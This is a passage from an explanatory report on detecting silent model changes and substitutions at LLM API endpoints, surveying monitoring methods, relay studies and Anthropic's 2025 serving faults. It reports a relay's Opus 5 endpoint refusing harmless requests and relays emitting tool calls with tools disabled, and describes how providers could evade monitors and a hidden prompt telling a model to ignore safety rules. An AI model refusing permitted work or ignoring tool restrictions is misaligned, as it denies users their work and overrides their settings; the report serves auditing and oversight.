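| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
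| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The average of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year probably underestimates how often endpoints change, because the rule ignores small shifts. A few steps of fine-tuning, for example, would be unlikely to push S above 1.0, even though log probability tracking could detect them on the TinyChange benchmark. The benchmark doesn't show how many changes the rule missed, because its results cover all possible thresholds, not just this one. However, two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is closer to 35.

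A date in the model name did not guarantee stability. Fireworks's endpoint for deepseek-chat-v3-0324, a version of DeepSeek V3 from March 2025, had three suspected changes between June and December.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers can check against a public copy. The other three were at xAI and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If we count Azure, xAI and OpenAI as the sellers of closed models, they had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year, compared with 1.08 for everyone else. The lower rate is good news for anyone certifying closed models, though three changes are too few to estimate it reliably.

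None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. At the average rate, they would have had about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3%. That probability assumes the endpoints change independently, but a provider's software upgrade is likely to affect several at once. OpenAI's endpoints were probably more stable than most, at least against changes large enough to trigger the rule. Still, by the 3/n shortcut, zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. One of Azure's two changes was on GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own endpoint for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o showed none in the same months. This difference is another reason for a certificate to name the host.

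No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues contacted some providers in June and July 2025 about shifts they had already noticed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That makes it more likely that the alarms on its endpoints were real, but Nebius did not say what it had changed.

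The 189 endpoints are also unrepresentative because they all return log probabilities, while only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached on OpenRouter (164 of 710) did. Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting GPT-4.1 requests for fewer than 16 output tokens through OpenRouter, although it still accepted them through its own API.

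### Border inputs

Some of the same researchers have since developed a method that needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, prompts after which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied.

The temperature formula explains why ties are useful. If only two tokens are likely and the first one's score is higher by g, the model picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)) at temperature T. Suppose an update raises g by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, a tied pair goes from 50–50 to more than 99–1, and the tester will notice within a few answers. If the first token already led by 1, the model picks it practically every time both before and after the update, so the tester sees no change.

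The low temperature matters as much as the tie. At a temperature of 1, the same update would move the tied pair only from 50% to 51.2%. The tester would need about 10,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this for very small changes. They show that the power of the best possible test, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens in contention, the square of the ratio is

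(d/T)² × p(1 − p)

where d is the change in the gap between the scores and p is the first token's probability. As T approaches zero, the first factor grows without limit. For a tied pair, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit too. For any other pair, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of the first factor, and the ratio falls to zero. An update could escape detection by raising both tokens' scores equally, so that d is zero, but the researchers show that a random change has essentially no chance of doing this.

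In theory, exact ties between scores should almost never happen. The researchers think they occur in practice because computers store the scores with limited precision and noise in the calculations can tip a near-tie either way, even at a temperature of zero.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. When two answers are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record the normal mix of answers, and a few more times at each later check.

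Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts and average the *total variation distance* between the old and new answers. This distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. They don't simply report a change whenever a token appears in only one set of answers, because that rule would cause false alarms. With only three new answers, a prompt that splits 50–50 between two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, even if the model hasn't changed.

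The researchers tested the method on a wider range of TinyChange variants, made from nine models. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and had an AUC of 0.9. Model equality testing had an AUC of only 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, so the researchers claim a thirtyfold saving. Border inputs detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log probability tracking was still slightly more accurate, so a tester who can get log probabilities should use them.

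Border inputs can be found on many more endpoints, however. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints from 34 providers, trying up to 2,000 prompts on each. They found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the tester has to search each model separately and may have to search again after a change.

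In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. The distance is exactly 0.5 when an endpoint that split evenly between two tokens starts returning only one. Eight endpoints changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. Although this is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, the two rates aren't comparable because the endpoints and rules were different. Eight changes are also compatible with rates from about 1 to 4.7 per endpoint-year.

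Unlike the earlier study, the trial included a change that the provider had documented. Together AI's public changelog records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size, and the monitor flagged that endpoint. The monitor also flagged endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud that served DeepSeek-V3-0324, which Together had redirected to a newer version on 23 January. The researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap.

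### A fixed set of prompts

A third method uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't need to search for border inputs. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests in each round and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. To compare two rounds, they take twice the average distance between answers from different rounds and subtract the average distance within each round. The result is zero if the two distributions match. They calculate the p-value with a permutation test, and the system accumulates evidence over successive rounds before it reports a change.

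The researchers tested this on models they hosted themselves, sending a new round of requests every hour. Most of their changes, including switching the serving software and reducing numerical precision, triggered an alarm in the next round. The exception was a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 rounds to detect.

On commercial endpoints, the number of alarms varied widely between hosts of the same model. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint triggered no alarms, while the endpoint at another host, DeepInfra, triggered one in nearly every round. It is more likely that DeepInfra spreads requests over machines with different hardware or software than that it replaced the model every few hours. If so, the endpoint is always somewhat unstable, and an alarm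 is weak evidence that the model has changed. A certifier would have to measure this background variation before relying on a monitor.

### Which frontier endpoints a certifier can monitor

Log probability tracking and border inputs both depend on API settings that developers have withdrawn from their most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can set the temperature or request log probabilities only if they turn the model's reasoning off. They can't do that in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither method works on these two. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a certifier could probably detect new weights by monitoring them in that mode, but would miss a change that affected only answers given with reasoning on.

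Anthropic returned no log probabilities when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025, which leaves border inputs as the method for monitoring its models. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instructs customers to omit the temperature setting, and reasoning is always on. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets a temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) imply that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other temperatures.

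A certifier who reaches Claude through OpenRouter might not notice the problem. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* and *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, the gateway ignores the temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet and Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A request for a temperature of zero then appears to succeed, but the model still samples its answers as usual. The search for border inputs would find many prompts with more than one answer, but most would be ordinary prompts without a tie, and small changes to the model would barely affect them.

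The fixed-prompt method doesn't need a low temperature, so in principle it suits these endpoints better. But 800 requests are cheap only if the answers are a few tokens long, and a model that always reasons first may produce many more. Leshin and colleagues report results only for open-weight models, so it isn't known how well the method would work on Astra or Fable.

### What a certifier can conclude from an alarm

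These methods all detect a shift in an endpoint's outputs, but they don't identify the cause. At Together AI, the cause was a different model, which would have invalidated any certificate. At Parasail, another host, an alarm in December 2025 followed a move to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed, as the company confirmed to Leshin and colleagues. When an alarm occurred on one of Chutes's endpoints, the token probabilities stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the system turned tokens into text, which would have had no obvious bearing on honesty.

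A certifier can't infer much from the absence of an alarm either. Chauvin and his colleagues' two methods examine only the start of an answer, so they would miss a provider that made its model more likely to stop early at busy times, which could cut a caveat that kept an answer honest. They would also miss a substitute model that handles only certain subjects, because a request consisting of "x" would never reach it. A dishonest provider could also recognize the monitoring requests and return stored results. Chauvin and his colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a large company, but a certifier can't verify that it does.

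Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their monitor as a first step and investigating more thoroughly after an alarm. A certifier would then have to ask the honesty questions again, which brings back the problem of small samples. Suppose an update doubles a model's rate of dishonest answers from 0.5% to 1%, and the certifier found no dishonest answers to the original 300 questions. A second test of 300 questions would produce at least five dishonest answers, the number needed to report a change, only about 18% of the time.

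## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

An alarm from a monitor does not show which model is now answering. To find out, a tester needs to compare the endpoint's answers with those of a *reference model*, a copy the tester knows to be authentic. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model can serve as the reference, and researchers have used such copies to develop three tests that need only text answers from the endpoint.

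### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the comparison as a standard statistical problem, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and several times to the reference model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the API doesn't show the tokens. (Statisticians call this measure a Hamming kernel.) The test statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

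MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "cat" and "car", and the endpoint answers with "dog" and "dot". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. Between the sets, the only match is the final "t" of "cat" and "dot", so the four pairs average 1/4 of a match. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1/4 = 3.5. If one model had produced both sets, the average number of matches would be about equal within each set and between them, and the MMD would be close to zero. The tester gets a p-value by shuffling the answers between the two sets, as in log probability tracking, or by repeatedly comparing the reference model with itself.

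Comparing answers position by position can miss a difference. Suppose one model answers a pair of yes-or-no questions with "yes yes" or "no no", equally often, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", also equally often. The MMD between them is zero, although they never give the same pair of answers. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in longer answers.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered copies of five open-weight models, using prompts that asked for continuations of 25 short Wikipedia extracts. Some copies were *quantized*, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save money, and others added a hidden watermark to their text. With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were computer code.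 The test nearly always detected when one model was replaced with another. The exceptions were pairs within Meta's Llama family. For example, it had a 76% chance of detecting a switch from Llama 3 8B to its successor, Llama 3.1 8B.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints at nine companies hosting four Llama models. Outputs from 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, along with three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Chance can't explain this, because at the test's 1% false-alarm rate, 31 faithful endpoints would produce 0.3 false alarms on average. Every endpoint passed at Together AI, which Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded, as the paper discloses.

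The 11 endpoints that failed may still have served the right model. The researchers compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, so an endpoint that ran the right model at 8-bit precision could fail. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. But the Perplexity endpoint's answers seemed less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could also cause, although the researchers had requested a temperature of 1.

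Even a missing space can make an endpoint fail a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran an MMD test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and it reported a difference in every trial. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

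### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. Sending each prompt ten times creates an unusual pattern of traffic, so they send 100 ordinary user questions to the endpoint once each. They repeat the questions only on the tester's own computer, where the reference model answers each one 100 times.

The tester then scores every answer. At each position in the answer, the reference model ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely next token, and the tester records the rank of the token the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high. The tester then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the reference model's 100 scores for the same question, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs the same model, its score is equally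 likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the fractions from 100 questions should be spread evenly.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions and rᵢ is the i-th smallest fraction. With four questions, an even spread would put the fractions at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the tester finds 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is about 0.02. If the endpoint's answers are all unusual for the reference model, with fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is about 0.61. With many questions, ω² for an honest endpoint exceeds 0.46 only about 5% of the time.

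Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power by varying the share of requests sent to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaging the results. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models quantized to 4 bits, slightly to substantially better than the MMD test. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.049, no better than the 5% false-alarm rate. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with average power between 0.86 and 0.90.

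On commercial endpoints, the test flagged a difference in 96% of trials of Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and 99% at Novita. When the researchers ran the same model on a different type of processor as a control, the test flagged a difference only 9% of the time, so hardware alone probably doesn't explain the result. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test against a provider who knows how it works.

### Where software tests fail

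Cai and colleagues tested the software methods available in 2025 against providers who try to save money without being caught. Asking the model what it is doesn't reveal a change of size, version or precision. A classifier trained to recognise a model's writing can't reliably tell a quantized copy from the original, which is why Zhu and colleagues left that method out of their main comparison. Benchmark scores are also unreliable, because the provider can treat well-known test questions differently. Log probabilities provide stronger evidence, but only where an API returns them.

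Statistical tests such as model equality testing are more robust to these tactics, but they lose power when the provider uses another model for a small, random share of requests. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the MMD falls to ρ² times its value for a complete replacement, because it is a squared distance. At a share of 10%, the MMD is 1% as large, and the tester needs about 100 times as many answers per prompt to detect it. The rank-based test has a similar problem, since ω² also adds up squared differences.

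Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware as a possible remedy. Another option is to look for individual answers that the named model would almost never write. A few such answers could reveal a substitute that barely changes the averages.

### Why honest endpoints differ from one another

A second drawback of averages is that they differ between honest endpoints. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes how two providers can serve the same weights and return noticeably different text. They may set different default temperatures. One may allow the model to pick any token, while another restricts it to the most likely ones. Some providers penalize words that have already appeared, add their own system prompt, or run the model at lower precision. Providers often don't document these choices.

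A tester who compares every endpoint with one reference setup will mistake some of these choices for substitution. Mei and colleagues found that the developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, applies a penalty that discourages repetition. When they left such penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, their test wrongly flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits.

Mei and colleagues define an honest endpoint as one that runs the named model in any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The test must keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every configuration, so they set the threshold by the one that looks most suspicious. This makes substitutions harder to detect. When they calibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test in the same way, neither detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. However, they had to adapt both tests for this comparison,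 and for the main comparison they allowed model equality testing only two answers per prompt from the endpoint. In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, it still missed substitutions of up to 25%.

### API-TAIL

API-TAIL measures how surprising each answer is to the named model. The tester runs the reference model over the returned text and records the *surprisal* of each token, which is minus its log probability. The model's probabilities also show how much surprisal to expect on average at each position, and how much it should vary. The score of the whole answer is

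z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the total surprisal of the model's own answers averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4, an answer with a total surprisal of 34 scores 3.5.

All these quantities depend on the temperature, which the tester may not know. The tester therefore calculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and chooses the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. If the provider has made every answer slightly more random, a higher temperature accounts for most of the difference. But the same temperature has to fit the whole batch, so it can't account for a few answers from another model that are far more surprising than the rest.

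Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest endpoint would produce about one such answer in 740. In practice, legitimate settings produce more. The study's thresholds allowed five to eight in a batch of 200. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute, about 20 of the 200 answers come from it. Nine answers scoring above 3 are enough to exceed even the highest threshold.

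Mei and colleagues checked for false alarms on 26 endpoints they classified as honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 0.069. They could not verify that the endpoints were honest, so they relied on the providers' descriptions and a short check that the temperature setting worked. They set aside ten others with features such as 4-bit weights or an added system prompt. One of those ten has a documented system prompt of its own, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

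To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated from the genuine model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings. The table gives the chance of detecting a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
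|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

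The power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. These results are good for a customer who suspects a host of mixing in another company's model.

All three failures involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model at the same size. It is the substitute closest to a silent update. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test's power to detect it stayed at or below 0.07, even when a quarter of the requests were substituted in an audit of 400.

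The platform's default settings may be part of the reason, though Mei and colleagues don't establish the cause. When they fixed the temperature, the same model was slightly easier to detect on this platform than on the third-party host. The test counts only answers more surprising than expected, so it would miss a substitute whose default settings make its text unusually predictable.

A real update would also replace the model on every request, while the study replaces it on at most 25% of them. A complete replacement may not be easier for this method to detect, because fitting the temperature removes differences that affect the whole batch, and an update affects the whole batch.

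API-TAIL's tolerance of different settings is also a problem for a certifier. Mei and colleagues treat a different temperature as legitimate, which is right if the customer only wants to know which weights the provider is using. But an honesty certificate also depends on the serving stack, so an endpoint could pass API-TAIL with the genuine weights and no longer match the system the certifier tested.

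### Resellers and the official API

The rank-based test and API-TAIL require the weights of the named model, so outsiders can't use them on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Model equality testing needs only answers from a trusted source. To test a company that resells access to a closed model, the tester can buy those answers from the developer's official API.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces a test called IRIS, in which the tester asks the endpoint for random digits, coin flips or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and each has its own biases, such as a preference for certain digits. A program converts each reply into 179 statistics, such as how often each symbol appears. A classifier trained on replies from the official endpoint and from likely substitutes then estimates the probability that the named model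 wrote the reply. If that probability is unusually low, the reply counts as a "tell".

The frequency of tells gives an estimate of the share of requests that went to the substitute:

share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the observed frequency of tells, a is the genuine model's frequency and q is the substitute's. If the genuine model produces tells in 2% of replies and the substitute in 60%, an observed frequency of 19.4% implies that 30% of replies came from the substitute. The tester can calculate this share only for substitutes in the training set. For an unknown substitute, the tester sets q to 1, which gives a minimum share.

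The tester first runs a small trial on known endpoints to measure how quickly errors become rarer as the number of replies grows. The tester then uses the result to fix the number of requests before contacting the suspect endpoint, which rules out testing until a suspicious result appears. On commercial models, IRIS detected a 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average power excludes pairs of models whose random strings were too similar.

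IRIS also detects differences between honest providers. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that offered the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the flags to real differences in precision and software. This sensitivity would help a certifier who wants to know whether anything has changed, but a customer could not treat a flag as evidence of fraud.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs of substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models in places where the developer doesn't, without disclosing where they send requests. The paper identified 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

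The team tested eight models in depth on each of three popular services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies to chosen questions with those of known models. Another three gave replies that differed noticeably from the official ones. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services.

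Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match makes a particular substitute more likely but does not establish its identity or the operator's intent. A fall in accuracy is even weaker evidence, because a faulty setting could also cause it. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so 11 failures in 24 is not an estimate of the failure rate across the whole market. On safety tests, the services' scores for harmful answers ranged from somewhat below the official API's score to nearly twice as high, so a certificate for the official API would not cover these services.

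### Twenty relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same idea to newer models and a larger group of services. It tested 20 relays, which pass requests on to other companies' models. Ten charged less than the official APIs and ten charged the same or more. The sample was not random, and it excluded services that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface.

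To find questions that Astra or Opus 5 could answer and cheaper models could not, the researchers tried 96 candidates on both models and on three possible substitutes, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.5-Flash. They kept 25 questions for each model, on recent events, factual details and difficult reasoning. They asked each relay every question five times and compared its accuracy with the official API's. They flagged a relay if the gap was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, or if it was at least 20 percentage points and close to significant.

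In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the others for at least one model. The difference between the price groups is suggestive at best (p = 0.07). Some of the gaps between a relay and the official API were much too large to be noise. Opus 5 answered 100% of the questions correctly through Anthropic's API and 40.9% through one relay. Another relay scored 41.8%, compared with 99.2% for the official API.

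Even without substituting another model, a relay could lower the genuine model's score by adding its own instructions. In an early pilot, Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing to answer. One relay's Opus 5 endpoint refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while Anthropic's official API refused one. When the researchers excluded refusals, they found no significant difference between the two. On MASK, those refusals could make the relay look more honest than the official API.

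The billing records also suggest that some relays add instructions. For one question, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. A long hidden system prompt would explain the surplus, but so would inflated accounting, and the customer can't tell which it is. The researchers flagged all five relays for accuracy in both rounds of the study. They could compare charges with account balances at six services, and at all six the charges matched the reported usage. Only one of the six had a large surplus, and it billed the customer for the extra tokens.

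Some relays also ignored restrictions on *tools*, functions such as web search that a model can ask the customer's software to run. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls to requests that had turned tools off, and 24 of these came from one relay. The official APIs returned none. No relay returned a tool call in the second round. The researchers did not run any of the calls. They also checked 3,332 responses to programming and installation requests for malicious additions and confirmed none.

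Wu and colleagues repeated the accuracy test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. They flagged nine in both rounds and 19 in neither, while five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five that lost their flag had first-round gaps of less than 9 points, so ordinary variation may explain those changes. Ordinary variation is a less plausible explanation for one relay that charged the official price. It was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's API on Astra's questions in the first round, but 24.8 points less accurate in the second. The relay sometimes claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This would make sense if it had started sending some requests to an older model. An honesty certificate issued to that relay after the first round could have become invalid within three weeks.

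A relay that passes the test could still be using a substitute for some requests. The researchers simulated this by mixing answers from the official models with answers from cheaper ones. The test always detected the substitution when Claude Haiku 4.5 handled a quarter of Astra's requests, but only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from Astra's own family, handled the same share. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same substitutes. They also did not test relays that actively evade detection, which a dishonest provider could do by imitating the official model's characteristic answers.

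### When the official API is the suspect

The relay study depends on the official APIs being genuine. If Anthropic had changed Opus 5 between the two rounds, the reference answers would have changed too, and a relay that passed them on unaltered would still have matched. A certifier checking Anthropic's own endpoint has no more authoritative source to compare it with. Comparing it with another official host can help a little. For example, a difference between GPT-4o on OpenAI and on Azure would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show which one had changed, and an update to both could go unnoticed.

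The other available reference is a set of stored answers from the same endpoint at an earlier date, which Gao and colleagues point out can take the place of a reference model. A test against these answers can detect whether the endpoint has changed since then, but it can't show whether the endpoint ever served the model it named.

That matters less than it seems for an honesty certificate, because the certificate describes the system that answered the certifier's questions, whatever the provider called it. Even if that system was a random mixture of models, the certificate stays accurate as long as the mixture doesn't change.

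Deciding which differences matter is harder. With open weights, Mei and colleagues could run a model in up to 19 legitimate configurations and measure how different they looked. An outsider can't do this with Opus 5. The certifier can record the endpoint's normal variation before issuing the certificate, but that record won't cover configurations the provider introduces later. If the answers then shift, the certifier won't know whether the provider changed the weights or the system prompt.

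The certifier also has to choose the prompts and collect the answers in advance, because nobody outside the company can collect more once the provider has replaced the model. The setup in Gao and colleagues' simulations would require 250 stored answers, ten to each of 25 prompts, which would cost little. But those answers are continuations of Wikipedia text, which may reveal little about a change that affects only answers under pressure to lie. The certifier should therefore also store many answers to the honesty questions themselves.

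## Changes outside the weights: Anthropic's serving faults and Grok's system prompt

Providers occasionally explain afterwards why an endpoint's answers changed. Anthropic and xAI have both traced episodes of bad behaviour, lasting from a few hours to several weeks, to causes outside the weights.

### Three faults in serving Claude, 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and on 17 September published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which reported three separate but overlapping faults. The company serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, using processors from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so each fault affected only some customers.

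| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's API | Share of requests | Amazon and Google platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 16 September at the latest | 0.8% at first, 16% at worst | Slightly affected |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | Not published | Unaffected |
| Wrong choice of token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) | Not published | Unaffected |

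The first fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

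Some customers fared much worse than these averages suggest. Once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A certifier who sends every question as a new conversation would measure something close to the average, which understates the problem for customers whose conversations started on the wrong server and who would get the worse answers nearly every time.

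The second fault came from a wrong setting on the Google processors that run Anthropic's own API. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Replies to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how Claude picks each token. The software discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. It finds the most likely tokens through a calculation spread over many chips. Some steps used a higher numerical precision than others, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed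 the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding another error, in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Losing the most likely token can reverse a factual answer. Suppose a customer asks whether a drug trial found side effects, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%. If "yes" is lost, the model can only answer "no". In reply to one of MASK's pressure prompts, that answer would count as a lie, even though the model's training had not changed.

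Anthropic gives no figures for honesty, so the effect on a certificate is unknown. Suppose Sonnet 4 answered dishonestly 0.5% of the time on the right servers and 5% of the time on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would have been 0.54%, within a certified bound of 1%, but in the worst hour it would have been 1.22%. The certificate would have become false at the end of August and true again by mid-September, possibly without anybody testing in between.

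Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed the faults. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores stayed high. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which might have caught the routing fault.

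An outside monitor would have struggled to detect the fault too. One check with border inputs takes about 15 requests, so while 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, only about 11% of checks would have included even one of them. A duty to announce changes would not have given customers timely warning either, because Anthropic didn't know about the first fault when it began. On 12 September, 38 days after the first requests went to the wrong servers, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place.

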